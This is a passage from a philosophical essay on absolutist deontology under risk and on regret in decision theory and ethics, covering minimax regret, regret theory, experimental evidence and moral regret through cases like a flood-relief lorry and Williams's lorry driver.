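Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, suggest a separate limit for each potential victim. You may then shoot both skiers, since neither faces more than a 4% risk of being killed while innocent. Huemer replies with the case of a soldier who can end a war in either of two ways, each of which would save many more lives than it takes. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile,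 killing a million innocent people. If the limit is 10% for each person, he may not shoot the brother, but he may launch the missile, because each resident of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of being killed. The limit is absolute for each person, but it permits an act that is certain to kill a million innocent people, as long as nobody knows in advance who they will be.

There is also the question of why the limit should be 5% rather than 4% or 6%. Tarsney derives one from the order of the outcomes alone. Suppose you have tickets to a big game this afternoon, but you may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house. For an absolutist about promises, the outcomes from best to worst are:

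1. You promised, and you paint.
2. You didn't promise, and you go to the game.
3. You didn't promise, and you paint.
4. You promised, and you go to the game.

If there is a 50% chance that you promised, painting gives you an even chance of the first or third outcome, and the game gives you an even chance of the second or fourth. For each outcome, painting is at least as likely as the game to give you that outcome or a better one, and for some outcomes it is more likely, so going to the game would be irrational. If the chance that you promised is 49%, the game is more likely to give you at least the second-best outcome (51% against 49%), so this argument no longer rules out going to the game.

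This limit isn't arbitrary, and it doesn't require averaging infinities. It also keeps the prohibition absolute whenever the chance of a violation is at least 50%. But a 50% limit is far too lenient for a judge deciding whether to convict someone who may be innocent. Tarsney treats it as a minimum and allows stricter rules.

### Deontological decision theory

Seth Lazar, the pragmatic consequentialiser, wants to develop his use of decision theory into a full deontological decision theory. He argues in *Duty and Doubt* that the central ideas of simple decision theory should not put deontologists off. He keeps expected utility but modifies it, for instance to let people do less than the best.

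If duties have finite weights, a 4% chance of wrongful killing counts 4% as much as a certain wrongful killing. This resolves the skier case, because if the lives you save outweigh the risk for each skier, they also outweigh it for both together. Huemer recommends finite weights for this reason. But a large enough benefit can outweigh a duty with a finite weight, so the prohibition is not absolute.

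Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, argue that absolutists can use orthodox expected utility too, by capping the total value of the lesser good, as we did with the shrinking headaches. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, saving lives is never worth more than 100 in total, however many you save, and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. The prohibition is then absolute for certain killing and for any risk of 10% or more, but a smaller risk can be right if it saves enough people.

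In the skiers' case, suppose saving ten people is worth 50 and each further ten are worth half as much as the ten before. Shooting one skier adds 50 and subtracts 40 (4% of 1,000), so it is right. Shooting both adds 75 and subtracts 80, so it is wrong. This removes the contradiction, because the second shot is no longer permissible once you have fired the first. But it does so only by counting the second ten people for half as much as the first ten, and they could fairly ask for a justification. Martin Smith objects to ceilings on similar grounds.

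A ceiling also makes people too cautious. With these numbers, saving fifty people is worth about 97, so saving fifty for certain would be better than a 90% chance of saving a million.

Some philosophers, including Sven Ove Hansson and Sergio Tenenbaum, doubt that any version of expected utility will suit deontologists. If someone recklessly endangers you but happens to do no harm, you might think they have wronged you, even though everything turned out as well as if the act had been safe. Expected utility theory scores each outcome without regard to how likely the alternatives were, so it can't count the recklessness.

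### Risks too small to count

Another way to save the prohibition, proposed by Chad Lee-Stronach in 2018, is to keep the pair of numbers and ignore very small risks. If you may ignore any risk smaller than one in five million, you may drive to the pharmacy.

Martin Smith shows that what we may ignore under a rule for ignoring very improbable outcomes depends on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose the rule lets us ignore a chance of one in ten million but not one in a million, and you give a friend a random pill from a pile of ten million, of which ten are deadly and the rest cure headaches. The chance of poisoning your friend is one in a million, so we can't ignore it. But if we treat each deadly pill as a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in ten million, so we may ignore all ten. If we treat each harmless pill as a separate outcome too, we may ignore every outcome and have none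 left to average.

Smith's solution is to ignore outcomes because they are abnormal, not because they are improbable. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. If a sober driver in a working car killed someone on a short trip, we would want to know what went wrong. If you picked a pill at random and it was one of the deadly ones, there would be nothing to explain. So you may drive to the pharmacy, but you may not hand over a pill, even if only one in a billion is deadly. Dividing up the outcomes makes no difference, because picking any particular deadly pill needs no more explanation than picking any other.

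This keeps the prohibition absolute except for abnormal risks, which people may ignore. It also avoids Jackson and Smith's problem, since under Smith's rules two abnormal outcomes are still abnormal when taken together. But the same holds for a hundred million outcomes. If each short drive has a one in ten million chance of killing someone, a hundred million drives will almost certainly kill somebody, yet such a death still counts as abnormal under Smith's rules. Smith accepts that a probable outcome can be abnormal and finds this troubling.

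In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) sets five requirements for a model of absolutism and argues that none of the four leading theories meets them all. Barrington's alternative, Filtered Maximization, gives outcomes a separate "duty value" and uses it to filter out acts.

### A thousand buttons

Tarsney also has an argument against any absolutist who tolerates some risk. It goes by small steps:

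1. Someone may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others.
2. So a thousand people may each do this separately, with different people at risk and different people to save. It is now about 99.996% likely that at least one innocent person will die.
3. So one person may do it a thousand times over a lifetime.
4. So they may do it a thousand times at once, by pressing a thousand buttons.
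5. So they may press a master button that has the same effect as all the others.
6. So they may press the master button even if there are no other buttons.
7. So they may press it even if they know that exactly ten of the people it kills will be innocent.
8. So they may press it even if they know the names of those ten.

By the last step, someone may knowingly kill ten innocent people to save ten thousand. Tarsney thinks the least bad place for an absolutist to stop is between steps 5 and 6, where a single choice replaces a thousand separate ones. But stopping there means you may press the master button only if there are other buttons you don't press.

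Someone who gives duties finite weights can accept all eight steps, and Huemer asks what evidence favours absolutism over a view on which rights have enormous but finite weight. An absolutist could point to step 8. If you are more confident that nobody may knowingly kill those ten people than that all the steps leading there are right, you have reason to think one of them is wrong, even if you can't tell which.

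## Is minimising regret a form of maximising?

A relief coordinator has one lorry to send out tonight. By morning a river will have flooded either its north bank or its south bank, with equal probability, and the roads will be impassable. If the lorry goes north, it will help ten families if the north floods and none if the south does. If it waits at a depot halfway between, it will help four families if the north floods and five if the south does. The coordinator could compare the average number of families each option would help, or could try to leave themselves as little as possible to regret in the morning.

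In decision theory, regret is a quantity rather than a feeling. It is the gap between what an option yields and what the best available option would have yielded in the same circumstances. Decision theorists call the circumstances that a person is uncertain about "states". If the north floods, the best available result is ten families, so sending the lorry north has a regret of 0 and waiting halfway has a regret of 6. If the south floods, the best available result is five, so sending the lorry north has a regret of 5 and waiting halfway has a regret of 0.

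A person can have more regret than someone else and still have a better outcome. The online essay *Choice begets regret* compares Kim, who gets 150 units of satisfaction from being a clerk and could have had 200 as a lawyer, with Liam, who gets 300 from developing software and could have had 1,000 from running a spaceship company. Liam gets twice as much satisfaction as Kim but has a regret of 700 to Kim's 50, because Liam missed a much better option. So it only makes sense to compare the regrets of options on the same menu, since otherwise having fewer opportunities could count as an improvement in someone's life.

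### Expected regret

On average, sending the lorry north has a regret of 2.5 and waiting halfway has a regret of 3, so going north wins by half a unit. It also wins by half a unit on expected utility, by 5 to 4.5. The two gaps always match, for the following reason:

1. Let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the utility of act *a* in state *s*, and let *M*(*s*) be the highest utility that any act on the menu yields in that state.
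2. The regret of *a* in *s* is then *M*(*s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*).
3. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages. So the expected regret of *a* is the average of *M* minus the expected utility of *a*.
4. *M* depends on the menu and the state, but not on which act the person chooses. Its average is therefore the same for every act. For the lorry it is 7.5.
5. So the act with the lowest expected regret is the act with the highest expected utility.

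Expected regret is therefore expected utility with the sign reversed and a different zero, so minimising one maximises the other. Someone who minimises expected regret may think differently from someone who wants to help as many families as possible, which matters for the guidance claim, but both will send the lorry to the same place.

Step 4 assumes that acts don't alter the probabilities of the states. Suppose a landlord is deciding whether to service an old boiler. A service costs 1 unit and a gas leak costs 10. If the two states are "leak" and "no leak", skipping the service is better by 1 in both, so its regret is always zero. But a service reduces the chance of a leak from 30% to 5%, which lowers the expected cost from 3 to 1.5. Minimising expected regret gives the wrong answer here because the landlord's choice affects how likely a leak is.

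The solution is to use states that the landlord can't influence. There is a 5% chance that the boiler will leak with or without a service, a 25% chance that it will leak only without one, and a 70% chance that it won't leak either way. Servicing it now has a regret of 1 in the first and third states, or 0.75 on average. Skipping the service has a regret of 9 in the second state, or 2.25 on average. The difference is 1.5, which again equals the difference in expected utility.

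### The smallest worst regret

People who can't put probabilities on the possible states of the world can't average an act's results across them. For such cases, the statistician Abraham Wald focused in 1950 on the rule of choosing the act whose worst result is least bad. According to Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, Leonard Savage called this rule "ultra-pessimistic" a year later and complained that it could make people behave as if they were completely ignorant, however much evidence they had.

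In Manski's medical example, a health planner knows the cure rate of an established treatment but not that of a new one, and will see the results of a trial before choosing. If the planner's policy is to adopt the new treatment after a good enough trial, they might adopt a bad treatment that did well by luck. That policy's worst case is therefore worse than that of always keeping the old treatment. So under Wald's rule, the planner keeps the old treatment even if the new one cures everybody in the trial.

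Savage proposed minimax regret, the rule of choosing the act whose greatest regret in any state is as small as possible. Under this rule, sticking with the old treatment is risky too, since the new one might be much better. Most people would adopt the new treatment if its cure rate in the trial were higher than the old one's. If every cure rate is possible, the planner who follows Savage's rule does roughly the same.

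Now apply the rule to the lorry. The greatest regret is 5 for going north and 6 for waiting halfway, so the lorry should go north. Then the coordinator learns that a road to the south is open. Sending the lorry south would help nobody if the north floods but twelve families if the south does. The best available result in a southern flood rises from five families to twelve, and the regrets change:

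| Act | Families helped (north floods, south floods) | Regret before the road opens | Regret after the road opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: go north | 10, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 12 |
| B: wait halfway | 4, 5 | 6, 0 | 6, 7 |
| C: go south | 0, 12 | not available | 10, 0 |

The greatest regrets for A, B and C are now 12, 7 and 10, so under minimax regret the lorry should choose B and wait halfway. But the outcomes of A and B haven't changed. Expected utility still ranks A, at 5, above B, at 4.5, and it ranks C highest, at 6, so minimax regret now selects the option with the lowest expected utility.

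The result is even odder when the options are compared in pairs, because the rule picks B from all three but picks A over B and C over B when only two are available. With only B and C available, it picks C because B's greatest regret is 7 and C's is 4. Someone who wanted the lorry at the depot could therefore get that result by telling the coordinator about an extra road, even though the lorry would not take it.

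The coordinator is still optimising, because on each menu they make the greatest regret as small as possible. But they aren't following a fixed ranking of the acts, since A would have to rank above B before the road opens and below it afterwards. Minimising regret therefore violates Brown's dominance condition, as satisficing does.

Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that minimax regret is menu-dependent. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics*, published the same year, sets out axioms that imply maximising expected utility and has a section called "The minimax rule does not generate a simple ordering". The second edition (Savage, 1972) lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

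Manski, who has done much to revive interest in minimising regret, replies that the rule keeps people as close as possible to the best choice, whatever the facts turn out to be. If the coordinator waits halfway, the result will be at most seven families short of the best possible, whereas going north could leave it twelve short. Wanting that guarantee is reasonable when nobody has any idea which bank will flood. It is much less reasonable when the coordinator knows that the chances are equal, because over a hundred such nights going south would help about 600 families and waiting halfway about 450.

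Manski also mentions a problem that resembles Savage's complaint about Wald. Suppose patients differ in something continuous, such as blood pressure, and the planner assumes nothing about whether patients with similar readings respond similarly. Jörg Stoye showed in 2009 that a planner using minimax regret would then make the same choices with data as without it.

The later paper *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) treated sensitivity to the menu as the mark of ambiguity, which is uncertainty that a person doesn't reduce to a single set of probabilities. The proof about expected regret helps to explain the connection. Suppose the coordinator considers several sets of probabilities, calculates each act's expected regret under each set, and chooses the act whose highest expected regret is lowest. If evidence about the river eventually leaves only one set, the coordinator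 is just minimising expected regret, so the southern road can no longer affect whether A is better than B.

### Regret theory

Savage's rule counts only the greatest regret. In 1982 Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, David Bell, and Peter Fishburn published related theories in which every state counts in proportion to its probability, but large differences count for more than their size. Loomes and Sugden's version starts from a choice between two options, *A* and *B*. If a person chooses *A* and state *i* occurs, they get the utility *a*ᵢ and also rejoice or feel regret, depending on how *a*ᵢ compares with the *b*ᵢ they would have had. The total is *a*ᵢ + *R*(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ), where *R* is positive for rejoicing and negative for regret. If they choose *B*, the total is *b*ᵢ + *R*(*b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ). Subtracting the second total from the first gives the advantage of *A* in that state:

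*Q*(*d*) = *d* + *R*(*d*) − *R*(−*d*), where *d* = *a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ

The person prefers *A* if and only if the probability-weighted average of *Q* over all the states is above zero. If *R* is proportional to the difference, then so is *Q*, and the theory agrees with expected utility. It departs from expected utility only when *Q* grows faster or slower than the difference. For example, if a difference of *d* produces ½*d*² units of regret or rejoicing, *Q* is 2 for a difference of 1 and 6 for a difference of 2.

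The theory can explain Allais's case, in which many people take a certain $2,400 over the hundred-ticket draw but prefer 33 chances in a hundred of $2,500 to 34 chances of $2,400. If each $100 counts as one unit of utility, *Q* is 2 for a difference of $100, 600 for $2,400 and 650 for $2,500. In the first choice, the certain money has a 1% chance of being $2,400 better, which adds 6 in its favour, and a 33% chance of being $100 worse, which subtracts only 0.66. So the person takes the certain money.

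In the second choice, suppose each gamble has a separate draw. The chance that only the $2,400 gamble pays is 0.34 × 0.67, or 22.78%, which contributes about 137 in its favour. The chance that only the $2,500 gamble pays is 0.33 × 0.66, or 21.78%, which contributes about 142 in favour of that gamble. So the person chooses the larger prize, as many people do. But if one draw decides both gambles, the comparison is the same as in the first choice, 6 against 0.66, and the person should prefer the smaller prize again. An expected utility maximiser would make the same choice whether or not the gambles share a draw.

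The cost of this flexibility is that preferences can go in a circle. Suppose that one of three valleys will flood, each with a probability of one third, and that the coordinator can fund one of three teams:

| Team | Valley 1 floods | Valley 2 floods | Valley 3 floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Z | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Compared with team Y, team X helps one family fewer in two of the states and two more in the third. The values of *Q* are −2, −2 and 6, which add up to more than zero, so the coordinator prefers X to Y. For the same reason they prefer Y to Z, and Z to X. Yet the teams offer the same prospects, since each is equally likely to help no families, one family or two.

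In a later paper, *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden extended the theory to choices among more than two acts. They showed that a person who follows the extended theory will not cycle through choices forever and can't be money-pumped into bankruptcy, even though their preferences seem to leave them open to a money pump. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, gave axioms for a version of the theory that drops transitivity and lets the preference between any two acts depend on what else is available. So a person may prefer X to Y when those are the only two teams, but not when Z is also available.

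That answers the threat of bankruptcy, but Gustafsson's argument requires only one pointless payment, by someone who knew about all the offers in advance. A regret theorist could reply that the payment isn't pointless, since the person is buying relief from regret. This is plausible if regret is painful, but harder to accept when the money was for flood victims, who gain nothing from the coordinator's peace of mind.

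There might still be a good reason for people to feel regret. In *Attention and Regret*, Vaeth (2026) derives that regret is the uniquely best emotional response to outcomes for motivating people to pay attention when deciding. This regret is stronger in simpler problems, where a mistake is more likely to be the person's own fault. On this account, people who care about regret may choose better overall because they think harder, even if regret sometimes distorts a particular choice.

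### Regret about features

Economists who study travel also use the word "regret" for choices that involve no uncertainty. In Caspar Chorus's random regret model, a commuter compares each route with every other route, one feature at a time. In a simple version of the model, a route's regret is the sum of the points by which other routes beat it on each feature. Suppose a fast route scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, a comfortable route scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 5 for both. The fast route's regret is 15, because the third route beats it by 5 points on comfort and the comfortable route beats it by 10. The comfortable route's regret is also 15. The third route's regret is 10, because each of the others beats it by 5 points on one feature. The model therefore favours the third route, even though all three score 10 in total.

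The standard version replaces each shortfall *d* with ln(1 + *e*ᵈ), which is close to *d* when the rival is much better and close to zero when it is much worse. The model is called "random" because it adds a random error term to each route's regret, and so predicts how often people will choose each route.

With only two routes, the model reduces to the ordinary practice of adding up scores. If one route trails the other by *d* on some feature, its regret for that feature is ln(1 + *e*ᵈ), and the other route's is ln(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ). The difference is *d*. Summed over all the features, these differences equal the gap in total score, so the route with less regret is the one with the higher total. When there is a third route, each route's regret also depends on how it compares with that one, so, as with minimax regret, a third option can change how a person ranks the first two.

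### Regret over many nights

Computer scientists and game theorists define regret differently for repeated choices. They compare a person's total score with what the best *fixed* policy would have scored in hindsight. Suppose the coordinator sends a lorry north or south every night, and scores 1 if it goes to the side that floods. If the floods strictly alternate, always going north scores half the maximum, and so does always going south. A coordinator who tosses a coin each night can expect the same score, and so has no expected regret, despite going to the wrong side about half the time. The standard is lenient because it doesn't compare them with someone who chose correctly every night.

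Low regret is a useful standard because people can meet it without knowing any probabilities. In 1957 James Hannan proved that there are methods whose regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever sequence of events occurs. One such method is to choose a policy at random each night, with a probability that rises steeply with the score that policy would have had so far. With two policies and a thousand nights, this can keep the total expected regret to about 19 points at most. Over ten thousand nights the limit is about 59 points, or about a third as much per night.

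If the floods don't depend on where the lorry goes, the benchmark is fixed, and lowering regret by one point raises the total by one point. As with the boiler, this no longer holds when choices affect what happens next. Suppose you and a neighbour can help each other every week. If both help, each gains 2. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 3. If neither helps, neither gains anything. Your neighbour helps in the first week and then copies what you did the week before, and you never help.

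Over ten weeks you gain 3, all of it in the first week. To calculate your regret, we keep your neighbour's actual behaviour fixed and ask how you would have done by always helping. You would have gained 2 in the first week and lost 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of −7, so you have no regret. But if you had helped every week, your neighbour would have too, and you would have gained 20. Some computer scientists use a corrected measure, policy regret, which accounts for how others would have responded. On that measure you fell 17 short, which is closer to how most people would judge a neighbour who never helps.

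### Do people minimise regret?

*Decision-makers minimize regret when calculating regret is easy* (Srivastava, 2019) tested whether people switch between minimising regret and maximising utility depending on how much effort the comparison takes. In a preliminary study, ten volunteers judged whether each item in a series was much better or worse than the last. They compared sums of money almost as quickly as plain numbers, but took noticeably longer to compare pictures of pens shown with their prices.

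In the main study, students in a classroom imagined a draw from a bowl of seven tokens and guessed which one would come up. For 54 of them, the tokens were numbered 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 35, and a correct guess would win that amount of money. For the other 53, each token stood for one of seven pens with the same range of prices, and a correct guess would win the pen. Every token was equally likely, so guessing the most valuable one had the highest expected utility. The students who guessed for money tended to choose numbers in the middle, while those who guessed for pens tended to choose the expensive ones. The difference was modest (Cohen's *d* = 0.41, *p* = 0.03).

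Srivastava concludes that people minimised regret when it was easy to calculate. But the study measures regret from the average payoff, so a guess has the least regret if its prize is near the middle of the range. If we measure regret from the best payoff in each state, minimising it no longer predicts a guess near the middle. Someone who guesses 35 has a regret of 0 if they are right, and otherwise a regret equal to the number on the token. Their expected regret is 15, against about 17.1 for guessing 20, and their greatest regret is 30, against 35 for any other guess. So minimising either expected regret or the greatest regret would lead people to guess 35.

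The students may simply have liked the middle of the range. Srivastava replies that this wouldn't explain why people who guessed for pens behaved differently. But the pens appeared in random order of price, which made the middle harder to find. In a follow-up with 90 new participants, half saw the same sums of money as before and half saw the top prize raised from 35 to 105. The increase shifted people strongly towards the top prize (*d* = 1.08), so whatever drew them to the middle was easy to override.

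Evidence from games is less favourable to minimax regret. The choices it predicts are often the same as those predicted by "level-1" reasoning, in which a player assumes that the others will choose at random and picks the best reply. *Do People Minimize Regret in Strategic Situations* (2020) reports an experiment with games designed to distinguish the two, along with data from earlier experiments. It found that "no one systematically minimizes regret".

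### Wanting to do what is actually best

These experiments don't show whether people *should* care about regret. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2026) thinks people plausibly should, at least in a particular sense. In *Regret aversion*, he defines regret aversion as a preference for one's chosen option to be more likely to turn out better, or perhaps far better, than the alternatives would have. He offers two reasons to think this preference is rational.

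His main moral reason is that it reflects some concern for doing what is objectively best. Philosophers distinguish what someone ought to do given their evidence from what they ought to do given all the facts. If the south is going to flood, the coordinator objectively ought to send the lorry south, even though nobody knows this yet. A conscientious coordinator might well care about their chance of choosing the objectively best act, as well as about the average number of families they help. Whether an act is best depends on the alternatives, so anyone with this concern has to compare acts state by state, whereas an ordinary expected utility calculation scores each act separately.

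The concern can only be partial. Suppose waiting at the halfway depot would help nine families in either flood. Waiting would then certainly not be the best choice, since going north would help ten in a northern flood and going south would help twelve in a southern one. But a coordinator who rejected the depot for that reason, and took an even chance of helping nobody, would be reckless. Minimax regret errs in the opposite direction, because in the original case it selected the depot, which was certain not to be best and didn't have a good average to make up for it.

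Wilkinson's other reason concerns fanaticism, which means preferring a tiny chance of an enormous good to a guaranteed modest one. Suppose we can either save one life for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. The gamble saves a thousand lives on average, so expected utility favours it. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argued that avoiding such verdicts brings severe problems, such as making rankings depend on remote events our choices don't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson now holds that regret aversion correctly explains what is wrong with fanatical verdicts. Someone who takes the gamble will almost certainly do worse than if they had saved the one life.

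The older theories of regret don't avoid fanaticism. Under minimax regret, the greatest possible regret is nearly a quadrillion for saving one life for certain and 1 for the gamble, so the gamble wins however small its chance of success. In the version of regret theory above, very large differences count for more than in proportion to their size, so the gamble looks even better. To avoid fanaticism, a regret-averse person has to care about how *likely* their choice is to turn out better, and not let the size of a possible loss outweigh that.

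Wilkinson concedes that regret aversion violates several widely held principles of rationality. In the three valleys example, if the coordinator prefers whichever team is more likely to do better, they prefer Y to X, because Y helps more families in two of the three states. They also prefer Z to Y and X to Z. These preferences form the same circle as before, in the opposite direction, so they violate transitivity. They also violate the principle that two gambles with the same chances of the same results are equally good.

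*Regret Aversion* (Wilkinson 2024), an earlier version of the argument, maintains that any plausible attempt to keep some concern for what is objectively best runs into the same problems. If so, we have to choose between the principles and that concern. Wilkinson leaves open whether violating the principles is a decisive objection to regret aversion or the principles are false. The case against the principles is weakest in the three valleys example, where the coordinator can see that the teams offer identical prospects and would still pay to swap one for another.

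## Should a good person try to have nothing to regret?

A parent bets a child's modest college fund at a casino and quadruples it. If the only alternative was to leave the money alone, the parent has zero regret in the decision theorist's sense, since leaving it alone would have produced less. But the parent still gambled with money meant for the child's education. Dana Howard, in *Transformative Choices and the Specter of Regret*, uses this case to distinguish regret from remorse. Remorse combines painful self-reproach for a moral wrong with a wish to make amends and an intention to act differently next time.

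Moral regret is the painful recognition of what one has done or failed to do. It includes remorse, but people may also feel it when they have done nothing wrong. Perhaps a good person is someone who tries to have as little of it as possible.

### Beyond reproach

The philosopher John Rawls (1999) defended a principle that sounds similar in *A Theory of Justice*. He thought a rational person should choose so that, however things turn out, he "need never blame himself".

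A person can do this and still feel regret. Suppose a teacher retrains as a nurse after looking carefully into the work and the pay, and the only local hospital then closes. With full information she would have kept her old job, but she did the best a rational person could with the information she had. She may well regret how things went, but on Rawls's view she has no cause for self-reproach, because she had no way of knowing that the hospital would close.

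The principle allows her to take risks if they are worth taking, so that if the worst she had reason to foresee happens, she can still say that her choice was above criticism. It doesn't require her to minimise her greatest possible regret, as minimax regret would. She doesn't even need to have looked for the best plan, since Rawls thought it rational to stop deliberating once more thought isn't worth the trouble.

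Rawls was writing here about a person's own good, but he noticed a resemblance to morality. Just as people shouldn't give each other grounds for complaint, I shouldn't give my later self grounds to complain about what I do now. He also applied the idea to justice. People choosing principles for their society without knowing their place in it should not agree to anything they might reproach themselves for if they turn out to be among the unlucky. Rawls thought his own principles met this requirement better than the alternatives, of which utilitarianism was the main one.

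The principle can't serve as an objective, though. Someone is beyond reproach if at each moment they did "what the balance of reasons required, or at least permitted". So we have to know those reasons and how they balanced before we can tell whether there is anything to reproach. Rawls also warned that a person without regrets may still have chosen badly, because they may have overlooked a much better plan.

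### The lorry driver

A lorry driver runs over a child who suddenly darts into the road. The driver is sober, attentive and travelling at a safe speed. Bernard Williams, who made this case famous, called what the driver would feel *agent-regret*, meaning regret about something one has done oneself, whether or not one was at fault. A passer-by might be just as horrified, but only the driver can think "I killed that child". Sussman (2014) notes in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* that Williams expected the driver to feel something like self-reproach. Williams thought that other people should try to console the driver, but that they would have some doubts about a driver who was consoled too easily.

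The driver has met Rawls's standard, so Rawls would say there is no cause for self-reproach. Paddy McQueen (2017), in *When Should we Regret?*, similarly argues that people should not regret a decision that was justified when they made it. We can accept this and still explain the driver's regret, because the driver regrets having killed someone and need not regret deciding to drive that day or driving in that way. *An encompassing account of regret* (Louise Richardson, 2025) defines regret broadly, as discomfort at things seeming worse, given something we value, than they might have been. The driver's regret fits this definition, which doesn't require a mistake.

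Williams also thought that regret can be fitting after a right choice between conflicting duties. In *Ethical consistency* (1965), he compared such conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. If Malory half believes that the supermarket shuts at eight and half believes that it shuts at nine, the first belief disappears once Malory learns that it shuts at nine. But someone who wants to go to a concert and also wants an evening at home will often go on wanting whichever they gave up. Williams thought duties were more like desires. If Malory rightly breaks the promise to Chris to help Sam with the burst pipes, the promise still matters. Philosophers call what is left over a *moral remainder*, which here might be an apology and a shopping trip on another day.

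Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that lost. The objection is fair, because if I take the fast train when I'm in a hurry, the low price of the slow one was a reason that lost, and I needn't feel bad about it. Malory's case is different because Chris, who was counting on a lift, has a claim that helping Sam does nothing to meet. That explains why Malory owes Chris an apology, but it's less clear that Malory also has to suffer.

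*How Should One Feel?* (2002), a doctoral dissertation, goes further and argues that a truly admirable person would not feel guilt or regret after acting in a moral dilemma. Among other arguments, it rejects the claim that painful feelings show a commitment to the values the person's act did not serve, since Malory could show that commitment by ringing Chris. This seems right about shopping trips, but it's much harder to believe about someone who has killed one person to save others and then writes to the family without feeling guilt or regret.

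### Keeping the score down

Suppose we use moral regret as an objective function. We score each option by how much moral regret it will cause the person who chooses it, and the person must choose the option with the lowest score. This rule has problems in three kinds of case.

The first is the person without a conscience. In *Reasonable Regret*, Maura Priest gives an easy case in which regret is reasonable. Tom has promised his sister to look after his four-year-old nephew, but he leaves the boy home alone when someone invites him to play golf. If Tom is an ordinary person, he will feel terrible, and golf might score 50. If he has no conscience, golf scores 0, a perfect score. The function therefore permits golf for the callous Tom, and by its measure the ordinary Tom should become callous if he could. Priest suspects that people who truly live without regrets lack some they ought to have.

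The obvious fix is to count the regret that would be *fitting*, whether or not the person feels it. Both Toms then score 50. But to get that number, we must first judge how wrong it is to leave a small child alone, so the function no longer helps us find out what Tom should do.

Minimising even fitting regret gives the wrong answer when people can narrow their options. Suppose Malory makes a hundred promises a year and breaks two, each because of an emergency, while a neighbour makes no promises. Malory ends the year with two moral remainders and the neighbour with none, so the neighbour scores better, although Malory is the one people can rely on. A defender of the function might say that the neighbour should regret having been so little use to anyone. Perhaps so, but weighing that regret against two broken promises requires a view about the value of being a reliable friend.

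In *Why You'll Regret Not Reading This Paper*, Mark Schroeder (2018) describes a doctor, Crystal, who tries to lose an option. She is applying for training in cardiology, and she prefers two lesser-known programmes to a famous one whose director she has misgivings about. A computer assigns places so that anyone who gets their second choice knows that their first choice would not have taken them. Crystal ranks the famous programme first and hopes that it turns her down. She could then go to the programme she really wants, and if it turned out to be a disaster, she wouldn't have to wonder about the famous one. The risk is that the famous programme may accept her.

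The last kind of case is a choice that changes what a person will later value. Imagine a law graduate who can join a legal aid office or a firm that tricks poor tenants out of their homes. The graduate finds the firm's work disgusting, but expects to get used to it. After ten years at the firm they would regret nothing, whereas after ten years at the legal aid office they would regret the clients they had let down. The firm therefore scores better by the values the graduate would have later, but far worse by their present values. "Minimise moral regret" doesn't specify which values to use, and if we reply that only the present ones make the regret fitting, we are again relying on a moral judgement that the function doesn't contain.

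Schroeder discusses a similar problem about having children. People seldom regret having a child, because that seems to mean wishing that someone they love didn't exist, but some people regret not having had one. Someone who wanted only to avoid regret would therefore have a child. The same reasoning applies to each further child, so they ought to have as many as possible.

### A warning or a cost

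The thought "I'll regret this" can still be worth heeding. Howard distinguishes between preferring not to regret what one does and preferring not to do what one will regret. Someone with only the first preference has as much reason to plan on antidepressants or psychotherapy as to choose differently, since either would remove the pain of regret. Howard allows that this pain can break a tie, as when someone is torn between a secure job and a chance to appear on a reality show. But a parent deciding whether to vaccinate a child shouldn't count their own future pain even as a tie-breaker.

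Regret can also be evidence that a choice is bad. If 80% of the people who buy a certain car regret it, and you have no reason to think your tastes are unusual, you should find out why. Perhaps the car loses its value quickly. The loss of value is then your reason not to buy the car, and the regret was only a sign of it. If you had already taken the loss of value into account, counting the buyers' regret as well would count the same fault twice.

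Future regret can be misleading evidence, even when it will rest on better information. Schroeder borrows a case from Donald Regan. Floodwater is about to reach a mine, and ten miners are all in one of two shafts, but you don't know which. All ten will live if you block the right shaft, all ten will drown if you block the wrong one, and one will drown if you block neither. You ought to block neither, since guessing would save only five on average. Yet you can be certain that you will later learn where the miners were and think you should have blocked that shaft.

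Schroeder also doubts that the pain of regret is usually bad enough to justify the weight people give it. Suppose Aditya can have $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $10 million, and the extra $9 million is worth as much to him as the first million. If we count the first million as 1 unit, the gamble is worth 1.8 units on average. He has only a 10% chance of ending up with nothing and regretting it, so for the sure million to be the better choice, the regret would have to make him worse off by more than 8 units, which is over eight times the value of the first million to him.

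Yet Schroeder finds that thinking about regret often settles major decisions, and believes this makes sense. Dwight has spent eight years building a small company. A large competitor offers to buy it and double everyone's salary, but it would drop the product he is proud of. Dwight can't decide until he realises that he could deeply regret selling if things then went badly, but can't imagine regretting having carried on. He turns the offer down.

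Schroeder's explanation is that people care about the stories they can tell about their own lives, and that some choices will figure in almost any later version of the story. *Narrative regret* is the failure to come to terms with having been the author of that life. Dwight asks what he would regret as a rule of thumb for finding which life he could accept having chosen. The rule fails for the decision to have a child, because parents who love a child will look for a story in which having that child made sense. They may not want to tell that story now.

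This is a plausible account of Dwight, but it covers only part of what a good person needs. A ruthless tycoon might regret nothing about his life story. Narrative regret can help people choose among lives that are morally acceptable, but they first have to know which lives those are.

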